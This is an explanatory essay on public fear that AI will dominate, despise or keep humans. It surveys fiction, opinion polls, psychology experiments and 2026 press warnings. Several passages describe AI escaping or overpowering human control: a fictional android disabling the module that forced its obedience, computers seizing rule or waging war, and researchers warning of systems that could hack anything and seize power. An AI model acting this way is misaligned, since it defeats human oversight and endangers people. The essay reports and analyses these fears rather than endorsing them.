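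The main character of the television series *Murderbot* (2025), based on Martha Wells's 2017 novella *All Systems Red*, is a security android, part machine and part cloned tissue, that has secretly disabled the device that forced it to obey. It could kill the scientists who have hired it, but it would rather watch soap operas. It considers them foolish and finds them embarrassing to look at, yet it repeatedly risks itself to save them. Murderbot is a good comic illustration of Bell's point that one can feel contempt for others and still respect their rights, though its scorn fades as it gets to know its clients.

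At the end of Wells's novella, the scientists win Murderbot's freedom and offer it a home, but a free android in their society would still have a human guardian. The machine turns down even this kind form of ownership and slips away, because it does not want anyone else making its decisions, including people it likes.

### Four hopes and four fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) provides the most widely used framework for comparing such stories. It surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. *Scary Robots*, a later paper by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, used the framework in a British survey and explains the pairs as follows.

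- **Immortality and inhumanity.** AI could help people live much longer, but in the process they might lose their identity and become more machine than human.
- **Ease and obsolescence.** AI could free people from drudgery, but might also leave them with no work.
- **Gratification and alienation.** AI could fulfil people's desires, for example as a perfect friend, but they might come to prefer it to one another.
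- **Dominance and uprising.** AI could give people power over their enemies, but that power might turn on them.

Each hope can become its matching fear if people lose control of the machines. A general who commands an army of robots has dominance, but if the robots stop taking orders, he faces an uprising. Cave and colleagues quote the earlier paper's argument that the hopes are unstable, because the conditions that would fulfil each one also make a dystopia possible. In *R.U.R.*, for example, Domin can free humanity from labour only by making a workforce large enough to overwhelm it.

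The works above fit the pairs with varying success.

| Work | Hope | Fear | What the pair leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Ease | Obsolescence and uprising | The Robots' scorn for people who do no work |
| "With Folded Hands" | Ease | Obsolescence | Compulsory happiness |
| *Colossus* | Dominance | Uprising | The peace that the computer does bring |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | Dominance | Uprising | The 109 years of torture after the war |
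| *The Matrix* | Gratification, for those who prefer the simulation | Uprising | The machines' need for human bodies |
| *WALL-E* | Ease and gratification | Obsolescence and alienation | A machine still obeying a dead man's order |
| The Culture novels | All four | None, for most citizens | Who has the final say |
| *Fantastic Planet* | None | None | Ownership and affection |

The pet story is hard to place mainly because it reverses gratification, in which an AI meets a person's wish for company. Here the person meets the AI's wish. Obsolescence doesn't fit either, since a machine that keeps people as pets has found a new use for them. Uprising is closer, and Cave and colleagues define it broadly enough to include the pet story, as computers becoming more powerful than people. But that definition applies equally to the killing in *R.U.R.*, the rule of Colossus and an owner's fondness for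 a pet, so it doesn't distinguish being kept from being killed or ruled.

A deeper problem with the framework is its claim that a hope turns into a fear when people lose control. A well-kept human could lose all control and still have a long life, no drudgery and every pleasure, which would fulfil three of the four hopes. Anyone frightened by that prospect fears something other than the hopes going wrong.

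Cave and Dihal set out to categorize only some of the fundamental hopes and fears, and their pairs still account for most of the stories here. Not every story of ease ends in disaster. Graham (2026), in *Work in the Future*, begins with a passage from Frederik Pohl's *Midas World* (1983), in which everyone expects robots in the factories to bring back the machine-breaking Luddites, but they don't return.

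### Stories from outside the English-speaking world

Cave and colleagues state that their framework of eight hopes and fears comes from Anglophone Western portrayals of AI, and they warn against extending their British results to the rest of the world. The anthropologist Beth Singler, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, said that most AI narratives are written for and by young white men. The Anglophone tradition has also borrowed from abroad, since Čapek wrote in Czech and Laloux made *Fantastic Planet* in French with a studio in Prague.

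Japan is the usual counterexample. A common account holds that the Japanese love robots while Westerners fear them, and there is some truth in it. Cave and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people in both Japan and South Korea are much more positive about seeing AI as a friend. Japan's most famous fictional robot is a child hero, Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy, who first appeared in the early 1950s. In 1928 the biologist Makoto Nishimura responded to Čapek by exhibiting Gakutensoku, a giant figure that could change its expression and write. Nishimura disliked the idea of artificial people as slaves. He thought of them as nature's grandchildren, because they were made by humans, who were nature's children.

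But Tezuka also wrote a bleak story of machine rule. In the "Future" volume of his manga *Phoenix*, from the late 1960s, computers govern the last human cities, which are underground. Two of the computers disagree, neither will give way, and they destroy humanity in a nuclear war. The people in the story had handed over their decisions, much as Minsky feared Americans would. The slavery theme also appears in *Astro Boy*, where Astro Boy's maker sells him to a circus and robots have to struggle for their rights. Since one artist imagined both futures, a national attitude towards robots cannot explain much.

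Comparative scholars have therefore tended to study particular writers, periods and debates. *Imagining AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2023) is an edited collection on how people in different parts of the world see intelligent machines. Its chapters cover subjects including evil and funny robots in Soviet science fiction, Satyajit Ray's Bengali stories, and several periods of Chinese writing.

In one chapter, the Chinese philosopher Bing Song argues that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions place humans within nature rather than above everything else. She suggests that people who grow up with those ideas may see a more intelligent being as less of a threat to their standing. Her argument is about philosophical traditions, and some Chinese readers today may know *The Matrix* better than the Daoist classics. Still, most of the English-language stories do assume that humans rank above everything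 else and could lose that position.

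## How many people fear that AI will dominate humans?

Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% of American adults surveyed said they were at least somewhat concerned about "AI dominating humans". The survey covered 1,509 adults between July 30 and August 4, 2025. No other published poll seems to measure more directly the fear that machines will rule people.

Verasight, a polling company, asked people how concerned they were about several AI issues, including AI dominating humans. On that issue, 21% were extremely concerned, 20% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not at all concerned, and 5% were unfamiliar with the topic. The scale had no "not very concerned" option, so people who were slightly concerned had to choose "somewhat" or "not at all". The 69% who expressed concern therefore probably include many people who seldom think about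 the subject. The 41% who were extremely or very concerned are a better guide to how many people are afraid.

Verasight also did not define "dominating", so one person might have imagined a computer with nuclear missiles and another an office where software sets everyone's hours.

### What pollsters have not asked

No major poll appears to include a question on whether people expect AI to despise them, enslave them, keep them as pets or use them for amusement. Existing questions match some parts of this fear more closely than others.

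The claim that AI will be far more capable than people is the easiest to match with survey data. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult US citizens between March 31 and April 2. Ten percent thought AI was already more intelligent than people, and another 44% thought it was very or somewhat likely to become so. About a quarter thought it unlikely, and the rest were unsure. The first two groups make up a small majority, although being more intelligent than people is a lower bar than superintelligence.

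In this poll, YouGov did not ask whether AI will judge people inferior. The nearest question was about consciousness, and 40% thought some AI systems were already conscious or would probably or definitely become so, though a conscious AI would not necessarily look down on people. YouGov also asked whether conscious AI systems should have any legal rights or protections, and 55% said no while 14% said yes. Most people would therefore deny conscious AI the kind of protection they would presumably want for themselves if AI became superior to them.

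Some of the poll's questions about how AI might treat people come closer to the fear of being kept as a pet. About 80% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, 80% about the manipulation of human behaviour, and 77% about growing human dependency on technology, compared with 45% about AI ending the human race. Manipulation and dependency already exist in milder forms, and someone can resent a bank's loan software without worrying about captivity, so these results do not necessarily show that people fear losing control of their lives more than extinction.

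Many people who worry about AI oversight also use AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 68% of Americans use AI for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024. People were more open to AI helping with some high-stakes decisions than to AI making them on its own.

### The British baseline

In 2019, Cave and colleagues published an earlier survey of 1,078 people in the UK. The respondents belonged to an online panel that the market research agency GfK managed for the BBC. Those who had heard of AI saw eight statements, one for each of the hopes and fears that Cave and Dihal had identified. The statement for the fear of an uprising was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us."

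Some 44% had come across this idea in the media or in conversation. Respondents rated their feelings about it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern (45%) and scores of 8 to 10 as excitement (7%). On a similar scale, 30% thought the idea likely to come true and 16% thought it unlikely, so more than half were in the middle. Only about a fifth expected it to affect them personally in their lifetimes.

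More people were worried by two other ideas, both of which might well be part of life as a contented human pet. Relying too much on machines that replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising concerned 51%, as did coming to prefer AI's company to that of other people.

The 45% in this survey and the later 69% in Verasight's are not comparable, so they do not show that alarm has grown. The surveys differed in country and wording, and Cave and colleagues counted only people who chose the three most worried points on a ten-point scale, whereas Verasight counted everyone who reported any concern. Counting only the extremely and very concerned lowers the American figure to 41%, slightly below the British one.

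Before showing people the eight statements, the researchers asked them to describe AI to a friend. The answers give a rough idea of how much people drew on fiction. A quarter of the 622 people who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. The film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* came up six times and *The Terminator* only twice. However, people can absorb an idea from a film without naming it.

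### Whether the fear has grown

Since 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. The answers reveal little about fear of being ruled or kept by AI, but no question about domination has been repeated over a comparable period. In 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned, according to a forum discussion of the poll, *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*. MarketingProfs reported a fall to 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024. By April 2026, the share had risen to 45%.

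Whether a nine-point change is real depends partly on the margin of error, the likely size of the error from interviewing a sample instead of everyone. For a simple random sample, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is at most 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of people interviewed. For the 1,099 people interviewed in April 2026, that is about 3 percentage points.

YouGov also weighted the answers so that people from underrepresented groups counted for more. The weights ranged from 0.051 to 5.017, so one person's answer could count almost a hundred times as much as another's. Uneven weights increase the margin of error. These weights had an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.809, so the usual approximation multiplies the margin by the square root of 1 + 0.809², or about 1.29. This gives 3.8 points, the margin YouGov published. The 1,099 respondents therefore gave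 as much information as a random sample of about 660.

If the 2024 poll had a similar margin of error, the margin for the difference between the two polls is a little over 5 points. The nine-point rise is therefore probably real, but the one-point difference between 2023 and 2026 could easily be sampling error.

The calculation doesn't account for bias from YouGov's opt-in panel, whose members volunteered to take surveys. Weighting can correct for having too few older people or Republicans, but not for having too many people who enjoy spending time online, unless that is correlated with age, education or another characteristic that YouGov adjusts for. Some pollsters reduce this problem by recruiting a panel at random. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) used a probability-based panel to survey 1,320 adults about AI in June and July. Verasight recruits some people through random addresses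 and text messages and others through targeted online advertising.

The overall number has held steady, but liberals and conservatives have diverged. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Another poll that month, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

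This division may be recent. When Clearer Thinking compared 16 concerns about AI in October 2025, political alignment had no statistically significant effect on how worried people were overall. Demographic and other personal characteristics together explained only 8% of the variation. President Donald Trump has since opposed slowing down AI development, and voters may be following him or reacting against him. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which worries about AI still crossed party lines. Of all respondents, 64% thought that AI was developing too fast.

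Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June a broader question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Fifty-two percent said it did, up from 37% in 2021, but nearly all of that rise came between 2022 and 2023. Adults under 30 are the only age group whose concern has kept rising, from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. Much of this concern may be unrelated to domination, since 71% of adults also expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

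Fear of AI doesn't seem to come mainly from unfamiliarity with it. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In the 2024 survey, concern was also higher than average, at 49%, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Neither result proves that using AI makes people afraid, because frequent users may differ from other people in many ways, and people who say they know a great deal about AI may be overestimating their knowledge.

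### How the wording changes the answer

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a poll published on September 30, 2026, reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% of Americans chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

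The two results are compatible because the questions measure different things. The first did not specify who would be behind the threat, so a person who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could say they were concerned. The second made people choose one danger, even if they feared both. Neither figure is therefore the total share of Americans who fear autonomous AI. Even if everyone in the 33% was also in the 73%, that leaves 40% of Americans who were worried about human survival but did not regard autonomous AI as the greater danger.

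CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days earlier, reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. This is consistent with the Quinnipiac result, since a majority can worry about something that only a third would rank as their top worry.

Many people also suspect that someone will use AI to gain power over them. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% agreed that AI companies and developers were encouraging the use of AI partly to give themselves more power. In the September poll by Quinnipiac University, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These people may fear being dominated by other humans who use AI. If so, a perfectly obedient AI would not reassure them, because it would obey the people they distrust.

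Polls that seem to ask about the same outcome can get very different results. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll reported by Android Central, 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". About seven months later, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Excluding unregistered people is unlikely to account for the whole difference. "Destroy" is a looser word than "extinct", and someone who thinks AI will ruin people's characters or society might agree with the first statement but not the second.

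People may also accept statements they have not thought through. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 63% thought AI was likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it, and 60% thought it was likely to become so advanced that it would help solve problems like cancer and climate change. At least 23% must have accepted both. The two views are compatible, since an uncontrollable machine could still cure cancer, but some of these people may simply agree with dramatic claims about AI.

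In March 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned that AI would do so. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because AI is a technology. The gap is small enough to be chance, but people might also picture a particular disaster when asked about AI that they don't picture when asked about "a technology".

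### Agreeing with a danger and ranking it

Most of these figures measure the concern people express after a pollster has described a danger to them. Far fewer people rank AI among their top priorities. In the poll that Jain reported, which ran from May 29 to June 3, 2026, only 6% of voters listed AI as one of their two top issues. Another 25% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but did not list it, and they made up more than 90% of all the voters who thought so.

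Voters could list only two items, so someone who can't pay the rent or see a doctor might leave out AI and still be very worried about it. The headline goes too far in concluding that these voters "don't care". Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly.

Some people may also leave AI out of their voting decisions because they doubt that their vote would change anything. In the British survey, 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. One person asked who was going to listen to an 80-year-old, and another thought that companies would go ahead whatever individuals believed.

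Some people may form their answers on the spot because they haven't considered the subject before. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that retested several poll questions on 2,444 American adults in April 2023, warned about such pseudo-opinions. Someone who decides during a survey that extinction is "somewhat likely" may not think about it again.

Survey answers also depend on how many dangers people can choose. When YouGov asked in 2023 about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 people to pick up to three causes they considered most likely, and 16% chose robots or AI. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid, while AI was five points ahead of the bees dying out.

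Limiting people to three choices can also distort comparisons between parties. In that poll, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans picked AI, the opposite of the party difference in 2026. But 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with only 12% of Republicans, so Democrats may have picked AI less often even if they were no less worried about it.

Most people say it is important to keep AI under control when a poll asks only about AI and lets them rate any number of priorities as important. In the October 2026 poll that Ortutay and Sanders described, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and fewer than half said it about competing with China.

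| What the pollsters asked Americans | Answers counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could future AI systems threaten human survival? (September 2026) | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% | Quinnipiac University |
| How concerned are you about AI dominating humans? (July–August 2025) | At least somewhat concerned | 69% | Verasight |
| Will AI destroy humanity? (October 2025) | Very or somewhat likely | 53% | Android Central |
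| Will AI end the human race? (March–April 2026) | Very or somewhat concerned | 45% | YouGov |
| Will humanity go extinct because of AI? (May–June 2026) | Likely | 27% | Jain |
| Which causes of extinction are most likely? (August 2025) | AI among up to three choices | 16% | YouGov |
| What are your two top issues? (May–June 2026) | AI | 6% | Jain |

The polls also differ in date and sample, so wording can't explain the whole range. People in the AI industry also issued public warnings in September 2026. Shortly before Quinnipiac's results, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. Some of the concern in both polls may fade as the warnings become less frequent.

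Open-ended questions also give an idea of how salient a fear is, because people raise their own worries. When Cave and colleagues asked Britons to explain what AI was, 7.7% expressed anxiety instead of, or along with, giving a definition. Many just wrote something like "scary" or "creepy". One feared that people "might lose control of our lives if AI takes over". The percentage is low partly because the question didn't ask about feelings. In open-ended interviews about AI that YouGov held with UK residents in 2026, 32% mentioned misuse and online harms that people inflict on one another with AI, such as fraud, scams and deepfakes.

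### Other countries and AI researchers

Almost all the polls that ask about AI overpowering or destroying humanity come from the United States and Britain, so it is hard to say how common the fear is elsewhere. General concern about AI varies by country. In a 25-country survey that Pew published in October 2025, the median share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 34%. The share was about half in the United States and Italy but only 16% in South Korea. People can be excited about AI and still fear being ruled by it, but the American figures are a poor guide to the rest of the world.

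AI researchers are less pessimistic about AI than the public. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 4,260 people working in 92 countries who had recently published AI papers. Only 9% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% in an earlier survey of the UK public. But when choosing from a list of possible harms, both groups had disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as their top three, and the public put worse customer service fourth.

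The researchers also answered an open question about what worried them most. Of the 3,718 answers, 3.4% were about existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. Another 4% were about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, and 1% were about human disempowerment. Even if these categories don't overlap, fewer than one in ten researchers named anything close to domination. The most common worry was deliberate malicious use, at 10.6%.

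The researchers could name only one worry, so their 3.4% is more comparable to the 6% of American voters who ranked AI as a top issue than to the 73% of Americans concerned about human survival. It doesn't show that experts aren't afraid. O'Donovan and colleagues take the result as evidence that extinction gets too much attention, and argue that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. The question can't establish that much, because a person might put malicious use first and still think extinction quite possible. The team criticises an earlier survey of 2,778 researchers for asking directly for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment.

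The answers also date from June and July 2024, before the AI systems and incidents that alarmed people in 2026, and only about 5% of those invited completed the survey. About half of the respondents thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey did not define, was inevitable. Of these, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not believe in AGI. One researcher wrote that they did not fear a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000 or Skynet, but worried about people using much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit.

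## Why does being looked down on trouble people, apart from being harmed?

Most poll questions about AI concern harm or loss of control. Social psychologists have also measured the worry that machines will take away whatever makes people special. They borrowed the idea from research on how human groups see one another, which distinguishes realistic threats to a group's jobs, resources or safety from identity threats to its sense of being distinct and valuable. A translator suffers a realistic loss if she loses her job to software, and a loss of identity if she keeps the job but no longer sees her skill as part of who she is.

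In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (2016), Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues measured realistic threat by asking whether robots were taking people's jobs or endangering their safety, and identity threat by asking whether advances in robotics were "challenging the very essence of what it means to be human." The two scores had a correlation of 0.65. People who felt one threat more strongly tended to feel the other more strongly too, but each score accounted for only about 42% of the variation in the other.

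Identity threat also differs from being looked down on, because a machine can make people feel less special without having any opinion of them. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* describes the philosopher Günther Anders's idea of "Promethean shame" as people's shame at the perfection of machines they have made. In Anders's idea, as in Butler's letter of 1863, people rank themselves against machines.

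### Robots that resemble people and outdo them

One theory is that people dislike machines that blur the line between machine and human. *Blurring human-machine distinctions* (Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, 2016) tested this by showing photographs of robots to 182 Italians. Each person saw a mechanical robot, such as a metal snake, a humanoid with a head and limbs, or an android built to pass for human. They then rated their agreement with four statements from 1 to 7, including that the robot seemed to lessen the value of human existence and that it would soon control humans.

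Androids scored 3.23 on average, humanoids 2.62 and mechanical robots 2.19. In a second study, 51 psychology students, nearly all women, rated all three types, and androids again scored highest, at 4.16. The students also thought androids blurred the boundary between humans and machines the most, and this seemed to explain part of their concern.

These results show which robots worry people more, but not that people were very worried. The neutral point on the scale was 4, so people in the first study mostly disagreed with the statements, even when they were about androids. The four statements also mix the two kinds of threat, since a robot that controls humans endangers more than their identity.

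Yogeeswaran and colleagues also tested whether robots' abilities affect how threatening they seem. They showed 311 Americans a short documentary that included an interview with either Geminoid HI-2, an android copy of its own engineer, or NAO, a clearly mechanical-looking humanoid. Some viewers heard that the new robots could lift weights and play tennis and chess. Others heard that the robots could do these things better than humans. Everyone then rated the threat from robots in general on seven-point scales.

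| Robot in the video | What viewers heard about its ability | Identity threat | Realistic threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Better than humans | 4.56 | 4.88 |
| Android | No comparison | 3.87 | 4.33 |
| Humanoid | Better than humans | 3.65 | 4.25 |
| Humanoid | No comparison | 3.74 | 4.49 |

Superior ability raised both kinds of threat when the robot looked human, but made no significant difference when the robot was plainly a machine. The experiment used only one robot of each type, so something peculiar to Geminoid, the humanlike robot, could have produced the result.

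In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots at work, telling some that the robots could disregard human commands and others that they could only follow them. Viewers who thought the robots could disobey saw robots in general as a greater threat, both to jobs and safety (realistic threat) and to human standing, and were more opposed to robotics research. Both threats helped explain the opposition, but realistic threat was often the stronger factor. So people seem to care about their standing, though perhaps less than about their jobs and safety.

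### Assistants without bodies

A chatbot has no humanlike face, so the findings about androids may not apply to it. The finding about independence does apply, but the effect is small. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 American adults, who read about an imaginary office assistant called Corion. The descriptions varied its autonomy (its capacity to govern itself) and its sentience (its capacity to sense and feel).

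In the example people read, the autonomous Corion behaved harmlessly. A cool breeze prompted it to switch itself on, drop its calculations and read about wind instead. In the first experiment, people who read this rated AI in general as about half a point more harmful, on a seven-point scale, than did people who read about a Corion with no autonomy. Autonomy increased perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, but in the largest, with 1,451 people, it accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in answers. Autonomy never increased support for banning advanced AI.

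Describing Corion as sentient increased perceived harm in only one of three experiments. In that experiment, people read nothing about Corion's autonomy, and those told it had feelings also assumed it was more independent. Pauketat and colleagues think this assumption may explain the increase. A machine with feelings seems to frighten people mainly when they suppose it will also act for itself. Describing Corion as sentient did make people more inclined to think AI deserves fair treatment.

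These experiments can't show whether autonomy threatens people's standing or only their safety, because the harm scale doesn't distinguish the two. A study from Milan, *When the Source Is Artificial* (Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the fear of being looked down on. In it, 138 people watched a short video attributed either to AI or to a human. They reacted more negatively when it was attributed to AI, whether or not the video contained errors.

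The researchers then tested what linked this reaction to people's intentions to use AI. Intergroup anxiety linked them reliably, but realistic threat and identity threat did not. Intergroup anxiety is unease about dealing with a member of another group, including worry about how they will judge you. Gabbiadini and colleagues suggest that with AI it can be a fear of being assessed, outperformed or diminished. The study was small, and because it measured all these reactions at the same time, it can't establish that the anxiety came first.

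These experiments show that people are uneasy about machines that resemble them, surpass them or act independently. No machine in the experiments told people that it thought little of them, so any estimate of how much worse open scorn would feel is a guess.

### How people defend their standing

Being looked down on can also be a warning of harm. Among humans, contempt tends to come with less compassion and less guilt, so people have reason to expect worse treatment from a powerful neighbour who despises them. That may be partly why realistic threat and identity threat often occur together. But people also defend their standing in ways that could not protect them from harm, which suggests that they value it for its own sake.

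The clearest example comes from the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) recounts how they noticed that when people discussed AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, the conversation drifted to what AI still couldn't do. Santoro and Monin listed twenty human attributes. Ten were ones that AI seemed to share, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love.

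About 800 people then read an article. Half read about the AI revolution, and half about the remarkable qualities of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential. In another experiment, telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that AI shared, but people didn't, and they considered logic as essential as before. In an article for the psychology society SPSP, Santoro and Monin note that they gathered their data before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and ask whether regular users still feel threatened.

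Other researchers have found that people change their idea of what makes us human. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, by Xu, Li and colleagues, reports three experiments with 920 people. Those who saw robots as having more agency, roughly the ability to plan and act, considered agency less important to being human. A third response is to deny AI's competence and refuse to identify with it. *Defending Human Identity*, Wang's (2026) conference poster on ten studies, reports that people who see gains for AI as losses for humans feel a greater threat to human identity and respond in this way. The effect is stronger when the AI is superior.

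All these defences let people rank themselves first by standards they choose. They would be little use against a contemptuous machine, which would judge people by its own standard. If it valued only speed of calculation, pointing out that humans have a better sense of humour would not raise its opinion of them.

AI may also make people think less of one another. *AI-induced dehumanization* found that AI with social and emotional abilities led people to see it as having a humanlike mind, and then to see real people, such as employees, as less human and treat them worse. The effect reversed when the AI had abilities that no human has.

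Feeling threatened can make people more willing to accept social hierarchy. *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments in China. In the first, with 270 people, those who read that robots might take over human jobs felt less in control of their lives, and those who felt less in control more strongly preferred strict social hierarchies. In the third, a video of highly capable robots had this effect only on people who had also read that society was disorderly and unprepared for AI. Hierarchy is relatively accepted in China, so people elsewhere might react differently.

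### The argument from how people treat animals

Monin told Simmons that when humans compared themselves with animals, they pointed to language, reason and logic as the traits that set them apart. Now that machines have these abilities, people put more emphasis on love, desire and relationships. But dogs also have desires and relationships, and plausibly feel something like happiness. So people rank themselves above machines partly by traits they share with the animals they rank below themselves.

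Critics of how humans treat animals have turned this weakness into an argument:

1. People may use animals for their own purposes because people are far more intelligent.
2. A superintelligence would be far more intelligent than people.
3. If superior intelligence justifies such treatment for one kind of being, it justifies it for any other.
4. A superintelligence could therefore use people for its own purposes with the same justification.

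The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the comparison famous in *Homo Deus* (2016). He advised anyone wondering how superintelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary humans to look first at how humans treat less intelligent animals. He conceded that the analogy was imperfect but thought it the best one people could observe. He also asked why people may exploit and kill pigs if an AI should never be allowed to do the same to people, however intelligent it is.

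Animal advocates made the core of this argument long before they applied it to AI. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that since greater intelligence does not entitle one human to exploit another, it cannot entitle humans to exploit animals. Adding a superintelligence to the argument puts readers in the animals' position. Rise for Animals uses this version, starting from a fear its readers may already have and asking them to extend the same concern to animals.

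The argument is a strong test of consistency. Almost nobody accepts its conclusion, so anyone who uses superior intelligence to justify eating pigs must drop that justification or find a relevant difference between the two cases. One possible difference is that any being above a certain threshold, the ability to reason about right and wrong, has full moral standing, and further intelligence adds nothing. A superintelligence then couldn't claim higher standing than humans, while pigs would fall below the threshold. But human infants would fall below it too, and a superintelligence might ask why the threshold is just low enough for most adult humans to pass.

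Another reply is that people are justified in favouring their own species, whatever its abilities. This avoids the problem of infants, but it gives a machine the same reason to favour other machines. A safer principle for humans is that any being that can suffer has a claim to decent treatment, whatever its intelligence. This would protect people from a superintelligence, but it would also count against much of what people do to animals, as animal advocates want.

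The argument is much weaker as a prediction. Its conclusion is that a machine could appeal to a principle many people accept, but a machine would act on that principle only if it had adopted it. Intelligence doesn't require adopting it, and a machine could learn from the same argument that the principle is bad. The human writing that AI learns from contains both defences of meat-eating and Singer's objections to it, so a system could pick up either view.

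A machine that adopted the principle might still do nothing to people. The principle would permit it to use them but wouldn't give it a reason to. People use animals mainly because they want food, labour or company, and they don't farm hedgehogs just because hedgehogs are less intelligent. A machine that did want something people have, such as land, could take it simply because it was indifferent to them, whether or not it held the principle. Some AI researchers compare humans and gorillas to illustrate a difference in power, and that comparison doesn't depend on the machine's moral beliefs.

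Human behaviour towards animals also varies too much to predict how a machine that faithfully copied people would treat humans. Pigs are often said to be at least as intelligent as dogs, yet many people who eat pork would be horrified to eat a dog. The difference comes more from custom and affection than from any measurement of intelligence. The same society may run slaughterhouses, protect wolves and pay for a cat's surgery.

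## How do the press, politicians and campaigners present the fear?

Public argument about AI in the autumn of 2026 focused mostly on extinction, and few people talked about contempt or captivity. But it drew on familiar images of superior machines: Frankenstein's creature, a robot army, a person stepping on an ant, a new species, and the joke about robot overlords. Each image frames the issue by suggesting who is to blame and what to do about it.

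### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, announced his resignation on X. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted his accusation that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon said that their safety work was inadequate, that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

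Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Coxon's post had over 110 million views according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and more than 150 million a day later according to *Fortune* reporter Forlini (2026).

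Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who was joining OpenAI's board, also saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's AI division endorsed the call.

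These warnings contained little about what an AI would think of people. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quoted Coxon as expecting systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". He blamed the companies building them.

Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. In this comparison, AI is an unsafe product, for which the usual remedies are testing and regulation. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for both in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), saying the country needed to "pump the brakes" until it had rules in place.

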